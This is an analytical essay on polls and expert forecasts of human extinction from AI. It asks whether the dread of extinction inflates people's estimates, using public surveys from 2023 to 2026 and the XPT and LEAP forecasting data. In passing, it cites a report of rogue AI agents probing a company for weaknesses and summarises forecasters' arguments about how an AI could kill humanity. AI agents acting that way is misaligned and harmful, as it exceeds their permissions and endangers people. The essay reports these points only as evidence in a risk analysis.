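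"Risk" is an ambiguous word here, because in ordinary speech it covers both how probable something is and how bad it would be. Someone who puts extinction at 2% may sincerely call the risk significant because everyone would die. The severity of the outcome then raises their answer without raising the probability they assign to it. On 10 September, YouGov asked Britons whether AI "ending all human life is a realistic or unrealistic prospect". This wording has a similar problem, because a prospect can be realistic without being likely.

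Fewer people agree when asked whether extinction is likely. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument between 29 May and 3 June, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity go extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

The 25% in Jain's title are the voters who thought extinction likely but did not name AI among their top issues. About 2% of voters thought extinction likely and did name AI. Roughly 7% of those who expected extinction therefore put AI among their top issues, hardly more than the share of voters in general. "Don't care" is too strong, because an issue can matter a great deal to someone and still rank third. But if dread had raised these voters' answers to "likely", it would probably have affected their priorities too.

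A YouGov survey for Yahoo in October 2025 produced a figure almost twice as high. Android Central (2025) reports that 53% of 1,770 adults thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, while 61% thought it likely that AI would "never surpass human intelligence". At least 14% must have given both answers. The two answers could both be true, since someone could use an AI system less intelligent than humans to build a terrible weapon, but most of these people probably hadn't thought about how the answers fit together.

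The share of people concerned about human extinction from AI is sometimes close to the share who think it likely. In April 2023, YouGov found that 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". In a follow-up poll that month, 44% thought this at least somewhat likely. Many people may answer both questions as if they had been asked whether AI is dangerous.

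Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, pointed out that the concern question is ambiguous because people could be reporting how probable they think extinction is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. It therefore asked about worry and likelihood separately in its own April 2023 survey of 2,444 adults. It estimated that 28% of Americans worried at least a fair amount in daily life about AI's negative effects, while 9% thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years and 22% within 50 years. YouGov's question had no time limit, which may explain part of the gap between 22% and 44%.

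| Poll | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Concern that AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Politico, September 2026 | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Extinction because of AI | 27% likely |
| Yahoo, October 2025 | AI destroying humanity | 53% likely |
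| YouGov, April 2023 | Concern that AI will end the human race | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| YouGov, April 2023 | AI ending the human race | 44% at least somewhat likely |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Worry in daily life about AI's negative effects | 28% a fair amount or more |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Extinction from AI within 50 years | 22% at least moderately likely |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Extinction from AI within 10 years | 9% at least moderately likely |

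Rethink Priorities also found that worry about AI correlated more strongly with expecting AI to do more harm than good than with expecting it to cause extinction. It suggests that people find losing a job easier to imagine than human extinction. If so, widespread worry about AI is weak evidence that people are thinking about extinction.

### Percentages from the public

In June 2023, Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,407 adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 15% and the mean was 26%, but the most common answer was around 1%, and about 13% of people answered exactly zero. Since the lower half of the answers can't average more than 15%, the upper half must average at least 37%. A severity effect of about 3 points can't explain answers that high, just as it can't explain the AI researchers' highest answers.

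Many of the people who gave high figures weren't very worried. In the same survey, 68% said that in daily life they worried only a little or not at all about AI's negative effects. Half of the population gave extinction a probability of 15% or more, so at least 18% gave an estimate that high but had little or no worry. Some of them may not worry because they think the danger is decades away. Others may not have meant the number, and Rethink Priorities cautions that people who answer with a probability don't necessarily understand what it implies.

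The college graduates who answered in percentages in 2022 gave a median of only 2% for much the same question. They were more educated than the general public and had seen less news about AI. Rethink Priorities also showed its respondents a statement from the Center for AI Safety, signed by prominent AI researchers and executives, that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Respondents probably read it before giving their estimates, which would have given them both a frightening prompt and a reason to believe it. Of the respondents, 59% agreed with the statement, but agreeing with it doesn't require a high estimate.

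In July 2018, a researcher asked 395 Americans for the chance that humans would die out, from any cause, within 50, 100 and 500 years. About half were asked about the chance that humans would "go extinct", and the rest about the chance that they would "be wiped out", which sounds more violent but means the same outcome. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly, and the combined medians were 1%, 5% and 20%. However, the poll could easily have missed a small effect. Answers to the 100-year question had a standard deviation of 23 points, so with about 200 people per phrase, the difference would have had to be 6 or 7 points for the poll to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

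Medians can also differ enormously between samples that read the same wording. In 2017, another researcher asked several online samples to choose the chance of extinction within 50 years from eighteen options, six of them below 1%. Two samples of more than 200 people each read the same question, and their medians were 1% and 0.00001%. If the two samples had read different wordings, a pollster might have attributed the 100,000-fold difference to the wording.

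### Which cause is likeliest

In an April 2023 survey, Rethink Priorities asked people to pick the most likely cause of human extinction. Nuclear war came first with 42%, and AI came last of the five named causes with 4%, behind climate change, an asteroid impact and a pandemic.

Extinction is equally bad whatever causes it, so severity alone can't explain why ten times as many people picked nuclear war as AI. They must have considered something else, such as the fact that nuclear weapons already exist and have killed people. Being destroyed by our own machines may be a more horrifying way to die out than most, but if AI did inspire a special dread in 2023, that dread was too weak to make more people pick it than asteroids.

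Severity could still raise the estimates for every cause without changing their order, and a ranking of causes cannot reveal that bias. Suppose someone's credences are 5% for nuclear war and 1% for AI, and the horror of extinction adds 3 points to each. The person now says 8% and 4% but still picks nuclear war.

Asking for a single choice can also exaggerate the gap between causes. If everyone gave nuclear war a 5% chance of causing extinction and AI a 4% chance, everyone would choose nuclear war. When YouGov had people rate nine causes separately in April 2023, 70% thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to end the human race, compared with 44% for AI. That gap is much smaller than the 42% against 4% from the single-choice question, but neither pair of figures shows how many times more likely people think one cause is than the other.

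Polls that allow up to three choices fall in between. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an August survey of 1,128 Americans, 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic. In Rethink Priorities' poll, which allowed only one choice, Democrats were far more likely than Republicans to choose climate change, while Republicans were more likely to choose nuclear war. An estimated 6% of Republicans chose AI, compared with 3% of Democrats, perhaps only because fewer Republicans had chosen climate change.

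### Naming AI without a prompt

Asking people about extinction from AI suggests the idea to some who may never have connected the two. The Existential Risk Observatory avoids this by asking Americans to list three events that "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years", starting with the most probable. It counts the answers "robots" and "computers" as AI, but not "technology". The share who listed AI rose from 12% in April 2023 to 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey. With 300 people in each survey, the last increase is nearly three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

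The severity of extinction hasn't changed since 2023, so it doesn't explain why more people now think of AI. They have presumably heard more about AI, which could include better evidence, more frightening stories or both.

The open question produces much lower figures than a direct one. In April 2023, 12% listed AI unprompted, while 44% of respondents in YouGov's poll called extinction from AI at least somewhat likely. Part of this gap arises because people listed only three causes, which leaves out anyone who would have put AI fourth. A fairer comparison comes from Britain, where Rethink Priorities collected similar lists from 1,452 adults in summer 2024 and estimated that 9% of the public would name AI. A year earlier, about 17% had chosen AI or robots when YouGov offered a list of causes and allowed up to three choices.

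Nearly everyone in the 2024 survey named three causes, while YouGov's respondents seem to have picked about two. That should have made the shares higher in the survey without a list. They were higher for climate change (58% against 38%) but lower for AI. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may find the danger from AI plausible only once someone mentions it, or may think of it but worry about looking silly. The share for nuclear weapons was also lower without a list (42% against 55%), but that may be because many people wrote only "war".

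If seeing AI on a list makes people more likely to choose it, the effect resembles the unpacking effect and has nothing to do with severity, because both groups of Britons were thinking about human extinction and only one was shown AI as a possible cause.

The Observatory calls its method rough and doesn't think the 24% means much by itself, because some participants contradict themselves or don't take the questions seriously. It still prefers the open question to asking for percentages, since many people will give a number, sometimes a high one, even if they see no existential risk from AI. That is a serious problem for any poll that reports a mean. But the open question doesn't measure how likely people think extinction is. Someone who lists AI third may think it has a 10% chance of ending humanity, or one in a million.

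### Before and after September 2026

The sudden attention to Jacob Coxon's resignation post and Evan Hubinger's reply could serve as a natural experiment if the same question was put to similar samples shortly before and after it. Pollsters do not seem to have published such a pair of results for extinction itself, but a few comparisons come close.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% around the time of the warnings, while concern among conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Human extinction would be as bad for conservatives as for liberals, so its severity can't explain why only liberals became more concerned. Political loyalty might explain it, since The Express Tribune notes that President Trump has dismissed warnings about existential risks.

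But the liberals could have changed their minds at any time in those three years. In that time, concern among all Americans also fell from 43% in YouGov's November 2023 poll to 36% a year later, according to MarketingProfs, then returned to 43% when YouGov asked again in June 2025. In March 2026, YouGov asked whether people were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, and 41% were. This would be a useful baseline if the question had named AI. Technology includes both AI and nuclear weapons, so concern about it should be at least as high as concern about AI alone, but people may not think of either when they read the word.

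Quinnipiac asked the same question before and after the warnings. In September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, which Quinnipiac describes as little changed since March. Opinion had already soured by the March report. The first weeks of talk about extinction apparently did not make AI seem much worse in everyday life, whereas in Hoes and Gilardi's February experiment, headlines about extinction slightly raised ratings of AI's capacity for everyday harm.

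Other September polls point to growing worry about AI in general rather than extinction specifically. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* describes a similar trend in Britain after a week of warnings. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, a much less severe outcome than extinction.

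A smaller burst of attention in 2023 fell between two surveys that asked the same question. Rethink Priorities asked about daily worry in April and again in early June, a few days after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction. The share of people who did not worry at all fell from 27% to 24%, and the share who worried a fair amount rose from 21% to 24%. Rethink Priorities estimated that a randomly chosen person from June had a 52% chance of being more worried than one from April, where 50% would mean no change. The statement may have reached few people by then, so September 2026 would be a stronger test.

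Even a large rise in September would not show that dread caused it, because the warnings also gave people evidence of risk, and other evidence arrived around the same time. Landymore notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down together, with support from Elon Musk and Sam Altman. On the day Politico's poll came out, The Express Tribune reported that rogue OpenAI agents had probed the AI company Hugging Face for weaknesses. Axios points out that Americans were already turning against AI before the warnings, over jobs, power bills and data centres.

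Repeating old questions about several causes would help separate these explanations. If estimates for AI had risen since the spring but estimates for nuclear war and pandemics had not, people would probably be responding to something specific to AI. If all of them had risen, the talk of extinction may have made every cause seem more likely, as general dread would. YouGov's nine ratings from April 2023 could serve as a baseline, but they are old, and wars or outbreaks since then could have given people good reason to change their estimates for the other causes.

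Answers from people who distrust the warnings would be especially useful for distinguishing fear from learning. In Politico's poll, 26% thought AI leaders talk about the end of humanity as marketing, while about half thought they meant it. The doubters heard the same frightening predictions but had little reason to treat them as evidence. If a pollster had interviewed the same people in August and again in late September, and the doubters' estimates had risen as much as everyone else's, fear would explain the rise much better than learning would.

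## The gap between domain experts and superforecasters

In the XPT, experts and superforecasters gave probabilities for outcomes of very different severity, from several causes and under the same definitions, whereas polls of the public usually ask about one outcome at a time. If severity raised the experts' estimates more than the superforecasters', the gap between them should widen as outcomes get worse, nearly disappear for minor harms, and appear whatever the cause.

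### Four months of discussion

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to Williams. All forecast the risk of catastrophe (more than 10% of humanity dying within five years) and of extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100. They also answered a random selection of 45 shorter-run questions, some about AI progress.

In the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, Ezra Karger described four stages of forecasting. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in separate teams of superforecasters and of experts from every field. The organisers then combined these into mixed teams, and finally showed each team the other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their numbers at every stage, and they wrote more than five million words explaining them. Teammates voted on whose comments had been most useful, and the winners got cash prizes. The organisers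 had spent about six months on definitions, and the one for an AI-caused catastrophe was three pages long, so vague wording is unlikely to explain much of the gap.

Rewarding accuracy was harder. The institute set money aside to pay for accurate forecasts about 2024 and 2030, but the promise of a payment in 2100 would not motivate anyone to work harder today. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, describes the long-run forecasts as incentivised, but the incentive was indirect. Participants first gave their own estimates, unpaid, and could then earn money by predicting what the other experts and the superforecasters would say. Karger cited some evidence that this helps, from a separate experiment with 1,500 members of the public. People paid to predict superforecasters' answers were about as accurate on short-run questions as people paid for accuracy itself, and both groups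 did better than people with no such incentive.

The institute's report mainly uses the estimates for which participants received no reward. Experts could therefore give high numbers to raise the alarm, and superforecasters could give low ones to look level-headed, without forfeiting a reward.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds. The AI experts' median for extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The experts' median therefore went from twelve times the superforecasters' to about eight times. Persuasion may explain little of even this modest convergence. Karger thought that news during the tournament might have reassured some experts. Many more experts than superforecasters also dropped out. If the most worried experts were the most likely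 to leave, the median would have fallen without anyone changing their mind, though Karger doubts that the dropouts affected the final numbers much.

Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence confirming what they already thought, especially when there was little risk of events proving them wrong. The people most convinced of the danger from AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was. Dread could make someone hold on to a high estimate in this way, but pride could too, and superforecasters can be just as stubborn about low estimates.

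### From catastrophe to extinction

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Gap in percentage points | Experts' median divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% | 9.9 | 5.6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 2.6 | 7.9 |
| Catastrophe caused by nuclear weapons | 8% | 4% | 4 | 2 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.55% | 0.074% | 0.5 | 7.4 |
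| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 11 | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 5 | 6 |
| Extinction from causes outside human control | 0.004% | 0.0043% | 0 | About 1 |

(The AI rows cover 29 or 30 AI experts, and the nuclear rows cover 13 nuclear experts.)

The experts' median for AI catastrophe was 5.6 times the superforecasters', and their median for AI extinction was 7.9 times as high, as expected if there is a severity effect. But most of the gap already exists for catastrophe. If the ratio had been 5.6 for extinction too, the experts' median would have been 2.1% instead of 3%, so anything that affects only extinction added less than one percentage point. Dread could still have raised the experts' figure for catastrophe, since the death of 800 million people is also terrible.

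The gap is 9.9 percentage points for catastrophe and 2.6 for extinction. It is smaller for extinction mostly because the experts' median there is only 3%, which can't be 9.9 points higher than another estimate. If dread adds points to estimates, and adds at least as many for extinction as for catastrophe, it can't have added more than 3 points to either of the experts' medians. About 7 of the 9.9 points must then have another source. This limit doesn't apply if dread multiplies estimates instead.

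These ratios are rough. The AI experts' median for extinction is one person's answer, the fifteenth-highest of 29. If that person had said 2%, the ratio would have been about 5 and the gap would have narrowed slightly; at 5%, the ratio would have been about 13 and the gap would have more than doubled. The superforecasters' median also depends on who is included. It drops from 0.38% to 0.225% when Hadshar counts only the 78 who completed a survey after the tournament.

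The gap also depends on the year. For AI catastrophe by 2050, the experts' median was 5% and the superforecasters' was 0.73%, a ratio of about 7. For extinction by 2050, the medians were 1.1% and 0.03%, a ratio of about 37. This fivefold increase fits a severity effect much better than the figures for 2100 do. However, extinction would be about as bad in 2050 as in 2100, so severity doesn't explain why the extinction ratio is 37 for 2050 but 8 for 2100. One likely reason is that the experts expected advanced AI by 2046 and the superforecasters by 2060.

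The superforecasters seem to have taken the stakes seriously. Hadshar reports that participants divided an imaginary $10,000, and then the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to reduce different risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share each time. Superforecasters put nuclear war first in only one case, when they were asked after the tournament to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of these risks. They evidently thought a probability well below 1% was enough to make AI a priority, which is how severity should affect a decision. These results don't show whether severity also affected their probabilities, or the experts'.

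### Equally terrible, with different causes

The experts and superforecasters gave nearly identical estimates for extinction from asteroids, solar flares and other causes outside human control, even though extinction by asteroid is as final as extinction by AI. This agreement counts against Karger's earlier idea that experts might be more worried about everything, perhaps because they were worse at judging small probabilities.

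It also counts against the idea that dread adds a fixed amount to every estimate of extinction. Adding even a tenth of a percentage point to the experts' estimate for natural causes would have made it about 25 times what it would otherwise have been. The superforecasters, who supposedly feel less dread, would then have had to overestimate the risk by almost exactly the same amount for another reason.

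Severity might still raise estimates, but only where evidence is scarce. Scientists can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, which leaves less room for fear to influence the number. Control could matter too, since Harris and colleagues seemed to find in the laboratory that severity raised estimates only when someone could still affect the outcome. People can do more to prevent a nuclear war or a disaster caused by AI than a solar flare, so their explanation roughly predicts a gap over the first two but not the third. But it doesn't explain why experts would lean further towards caution than superforecasters.

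Domain experts' probabilities of extinction by 2100 are 7.9 times superforecasters' for AI and 7.4 times for nuclear weapons. The similarity is probably a coincidence rather than a sign that dread of extinction raised both ratios, because the ratios for extinction by 2050 are 37 and 12.

Experts in other fields provide a better comparison. Like the nuclear specialists, they gave nuclear catastrophe by 2100 an 8% chance, but their median for nuclear extinction was 0.19%, compared with the specialists' 0.55%. Extinction would be equally bad for both groups, so if experts in general were more prone to dread, those in other fields should have given similarly high estimates. The difference more likely comes from what nuclear specialists know, or from who chooses to specialise in nuclear risk, though 13 people are too few to be sure.

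Superforecasters also distinguished sharply between causes:

| Cause | Superforecasters' median for catastrophe by 2100 | Superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Causes outside human control | 0.05% | 0.0043% |

(The figures for pathogens come from a separate survey after the tournament. The institute's funders had worried that discussing them in the tournament could spread dangerous information.)

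The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but only a fifth as likely to kill nearly everyone. They must have thought about how each disaster would unfold and who might survive, because extinction is equally bad either way, and a reaction to its badness would not reverse the order. The experts also considered what happens after a catastrophe, since their median probability of extinction was a quarter of their median for catastrophe with AI, but only about 7% with nuclear weapons.

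Participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for biological and nuclear risks, which does fit a general tendency to dread. A person who finds the end of humanity especially frightening might overestimate every path to it. But someone might instead believe that societies are fragile, or that AI will make biological weapons easier to build. Karger considers both explanations plausible and accepts that some participants may be too pessimistic or too optimistic about everything.

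### An event that kills fifty people

In the tournament, even the milder threshold meant hundreds of millions of deaths. In the ninth wave of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's repeated survey, panelists estimated the chance of a far smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that would kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives median estimates of 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public, collected between 19 May and 10 June 2026.

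The superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than the experts. Both groups gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2035. They most often expected it to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

This result and the tournament's figures cover three levels of severity for AI. Williams reports a similar series for nuclear weapons, starting with a single attack that kills more than 1,000 people.

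| Outcome | Year | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' median divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage (LEAP) | 2050 | 62% | 70% | 0.9 |
| AI catastrophe (XPT) | 2050 | 5% | 0.73% | 7 |
| Extinction caused by AI (XPT) | 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% | 37 |
| Nuclear weapon kills more than 1,000 people (XPT) | 2030 | 4.5% | 4% | 1.1 |
| Nuclear catastrophe (XPT) | 2030 | 1% | 0.5% | 2 |
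| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons (XPT) | 2030 | 0.02% | 0.001% | 20 |

In both series, domain experts and superforecasters roughly agree about the smallest harm and differ most about extinction. This is the best evidence in the forecasts for a severity effect.

Ratios can mislead when probabilities are high, because no estimate can be seven times 70%, but that doesn't explain why the experts and superforecasters agreed about small AI harms. If the experts' odds had been higher than the superforecasters' by the same factor as for AI catastrophe by 2050, the experts would have said about 94%.

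The comparison is also weaker because LEAP and the tournament used different experts and took place four years apart, during which AI progressed rapidly. Superforecasters may have become more worried in that time, which would make the gap over small harms look smaller than it was in 2022. The LEAP question also includes purely financial damage. The nuclear series avoids these problems because all of its figures come from the tournament, but only four nuclear experts answered the question about a single attack.

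Worse outcomes are also less likely, so a gap that seems to grow with severity may be growing with rarity. The public's answers on nuclear weapons by 2030 suggest how this could happen. In the survey that accompanied the tournament, the public gave a median of 7% for an attack that kills more than 1,000 people, 4% for a catastrophe and 1% for extinction. The 7% is less than twice the superforecasters' figure, but the 1% is 1,000 times theirs. Most of that 1,000-fold difference probably comes from how people use percentages, since respondents gave far lower estimates of extinction when the same survey asked for odds after a list of rare events.

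Experts may have the same difficulty to a lesser degree. They gave tiny probabilities for natural causes, but there they could start from known frequencies. Without such frequencies, an expert who thinks nuclear extinction by 2030 is extremely unlikely might write 0.02%, while a superforecaster with the same impression might write 0.001%.

### The same catastrophe under different assumptions

LEAP also asked about the chance of an AI catastrophe under two scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The experts' medians were:

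| AI catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The outcome is the same in both columns, so the fivefold difference by 2100 must come from what the experts were told to assume about AI. Their estimates evidently depend on their view of the world as well as on any dread. Dread could still have doubled every figure in the table. The experts' actual credences for 2100 would then be 1% and 5%, and the ratio between them would be the same. The rapid scenario may also be more frightening to read, though it also gives people better reasons to worry.

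The experts responded similarly to a much less dramatic question. They expected losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI to reach $46 billion in 2031 if progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The median expert also attributed more of the total risk of global catastrophe to AI in the rapid scenario (67%) than in the slow one (about 30%).

Without either scenario, the LEAP experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). In 2022, the tournament's AI experts gave 0.35% and 5%. The two groups are different, but four more years of public warnings have not obviously made experts more pessimistic. The 2030 figures are a little less reassuring than they look, because the LEAP experts were estimating the risk over about half as many years.

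Changing the time limit for the same outcome can also change the gap a lot. After the tournament, participants estimated the probability of human extinction assuming that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour, would arrive by 2070. For extinction by 2100, the AI experts' median was 6% and the superforecasters' was 1%, a ratio of 6. For extinction by 2200, the medians were 7% and 3%, a ratio of a little over 2. Hadshar also reports that the superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction from AI when they assumed that this technology would arrive. That comparison is less reliable because the later question did not say that AI had to be the cause, and the superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause was already 1% without that assumption.

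After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a project with 22 people in two groups, chosen because they disagreed about AI risk. The worried group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Karger said the answers were 40% and 30% when the period was 1,000 years and the question covered a broader set of disasters that were still horrific, including the death of half of humanity combined with a large fall in wellbeing. The sceptics seem to have doubted that disaster would come this century more than they doubted that AI could cause one.

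### Disagreement about escalation

A gap that grows with severity doesn't require dread. It can also arise when two groups agree about small accidents but disagree about how often accidents turn into disasters. Suppose both groups give a serious AI accident a 60% chance, and consider how such an accident might escalate:

| | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious accident | 60% | 60% | 1 |
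| Chance that it leads to a catastrophe | 10% | 2% | 5 |
| Resulting chance of catastrophe | 6% | 1.2% | 5 |
| Chance that the catastrophe leads to extinction | 20% | 4% | 5 |
| Resulting chance of extinction | 1.2% | 0.048% | 25 |

The invented ratios of 1, 5 and 25 resemble the ratios for 2050, even though nobody in the example adjusted an estimate because an outcome was bad. The ratios grow because the groups differ by the same factor at each step and these differences multiply. The medians would be exactly the same if dread had instead raised the experts' estimates by a factor of 5 for catastrophe and 25 for extinction.

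In their written arguments, the participants did disagree about escalation. According to Hadshar, those with low estimates of AI risk argued that killing everyone would be a huge logistical problem, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI system would have little reason to make the effort to reach them. Those with high estimates listed possible methods, including engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains, and pointed out that an AI system might need to succeed only once. In LEAP, some forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

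The nuclear forecasters disagreed specifically about nuclear winter. Some thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could block enough sunlight to cause a catastrophic one, while others doubted that a global nuclear war would. Williams suggests that the two groups may have disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of nuclear conflict. That would explain why they gave similar estimates for a single attack but very different ones for extinction.

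Written arguments can't show whether fear influenced a forecast, because a frightened person can also find arguments. One nuclear team noticed the same problem in research on nuclear winter. Much of it comes from people who have campaigned for arms control, and the team couldn't tell whether frightening results had led these researchers to campaign or the other way round.

A better test would use an outcome that requires AI to transform the world but isn't terrible. If the experts' estimates were also much higher than the superforecasters' for that outcome, dread would be an unlikely explanation for the gap. One such question in the tournament was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. The AI experts gave this a 25% chance and the superforecasters 2–3%, a ratio at least as large as the one for extinction from AI. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts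 on AI risk and timelines* also lists very large economic growth among the main disagreements, while participants agreed more about what AI would do in the near term.

The experts gave rapid growth a probability about ten times as high as the superforecasters did, although a boom is not a frightening outcome in itself. People who expect AI to become very powerful may still associate growth with a loss of control, so the question isn't completely separate from danger. In the survey after the tournament, participants also estimated the probability of extinction by 2100, assuming that such growth would occur by 2070. The median was 3% among AI experts, only 23 of whom answered, and 1% among superforecasters. The ratio of the experts' median to the superforecasters' was therefore 3, compared with 6 for extinction from any cause in the main tournament.

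## Other explanations of the gap

Neither the experts nor the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were chosen at random. Part of the gap between them may therefore be a selection effect, caused by who joined each group rather than by anything they learned there.

### Who took part

The Forecasting Research Institute looked for experts by contacting existential-risk organisations, university departments and company laboratories, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter. About 500 people applied, and the institute chose 80. In the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, Ezra Karger called them a convenience sample of people willing to spend four months on forecasts. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as one of the main threats to humanity. In the previous year, 44% of the experts and 11% of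 the superforecasters had spent more than 200 hours on work directly related to existential risk.

The AI experts' median estimate of 3% could depend heavily on those who had been to a meetup. Suppose 42% of the AI experts had been to one, and all of them gave higher estimates than the rest. Only about one in seven of the rest would then have given an estimate of 3% or more, and the median for the rest could be far lower. Splitting the forecasts by attendance would show how much the two groups' estimates differed.

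ESPAI is the best evidence against this explanation, since it recruited researchers without mentioning risk and still got a median of 5%. Its question was broader and many researchers never replied, but even so, people don't seem to need a connection with effective altruism to give an estimate of a few per cent.

About 51% of the experts reportedly dropped out of the tournament, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Long tournaments are a familiar pastime for superforecasters, but for most experts this one was an unusual addition to a full-time job. The experts who agreed to take part may have been unusually open to strange ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone, but this is a guess. Dropping out can't have changed the AI medians much, because they cover 29 or 30 of the 32 AI experts. Either few AI experts left, or the institute counted the last forecasts of those who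 did.

Selection may also have made the gap look smaller than it is. Karger suggested that the most worried experts might have been too busy working on the dangers to join, though he was not very concerned because the experts' estimates resembled those in earlier surveys. Three superforecasters declined because they thought the experts were wrong and the questions would be no fun. If many others stayed away for the same reason, superforecasters as a whole are less worried than the ones who took part.

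A survey of AI safety leaders suggests how far selection can move a median. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leading figures in the field, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. That median is five times the one in ESPAI, for a comparably bad outcome. More than two years of AI progress separate the surveys, and the leaders interpreted disempowerment differently (one put extinction itself below 10%). But most of the difference probably arises because people who think AI is very dangerous are more likely to go on to lead organisations that try to make it safe.

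This doesn't mean they are wrong. Suppose 100 engineers inspect a dam, and the 20 who think it might fail form a committee to get it repaired. A survey of the committee will find far more worry than a survey of all 100, whether or not the dam is sound. Only examining the dam can show whether the 20 are nervous people or the ones who noticed the cracks.

Superforecasters are also selected for their accuracy on short-term questions, which in one large project stayed open for an average of only 214 days. Most things change little in that time, so the selection may favour people who expect little change. It is unknown whether the same habit improves forecasts for 2100.

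Selection and dread can also work together. If people who find extinction especially frightening are more likely to make a career of preventing it, and their fear has raised their estimates, then the experts' median could partly reflect a severity effect. Comparing experts with non-experts today would be less informative than comparing estimates the two groups gave before the experts entered the field, especially if researchers had also measured how frightening each person found the idea.

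### What each side expected of AI

The experts expected AI to progress faster than the superforecasters did, and their forecasts were more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the 2022 forecasts with what had happened by mid-2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual results.

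| Actual result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts expected AI to reach the level of an Olympiad gold in 2030 and the superforecasters expected it in 2035, but AI systems did so in July 2025.

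These results are a good reason to prefer the experts' view of AI progress, but how good depends on whether the four results had a common cause. If they all happened because language models improved faster than expected, they count as one surprise, which was two to four times as probable according to the experts' forecasts. If they were independent, the factors multiply, making the four results together about 65 times as probable.

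The short-run forecasts are weak evidence about how dangerous AI is. Across the 38 questions with known answers, the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and accuracy had no significant correlation with estimates of long-run risk. Before the answers were known, Karger had compared the third of participants who were most worried about AI with the third who were least worried, and their short-run forecasts hardly differed.

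The 38 questions may be a poor test of the judgment needed to forecast 2100. Many of them concerned rare events or slow trends, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change. A person could do well on such questions without understanding AI.

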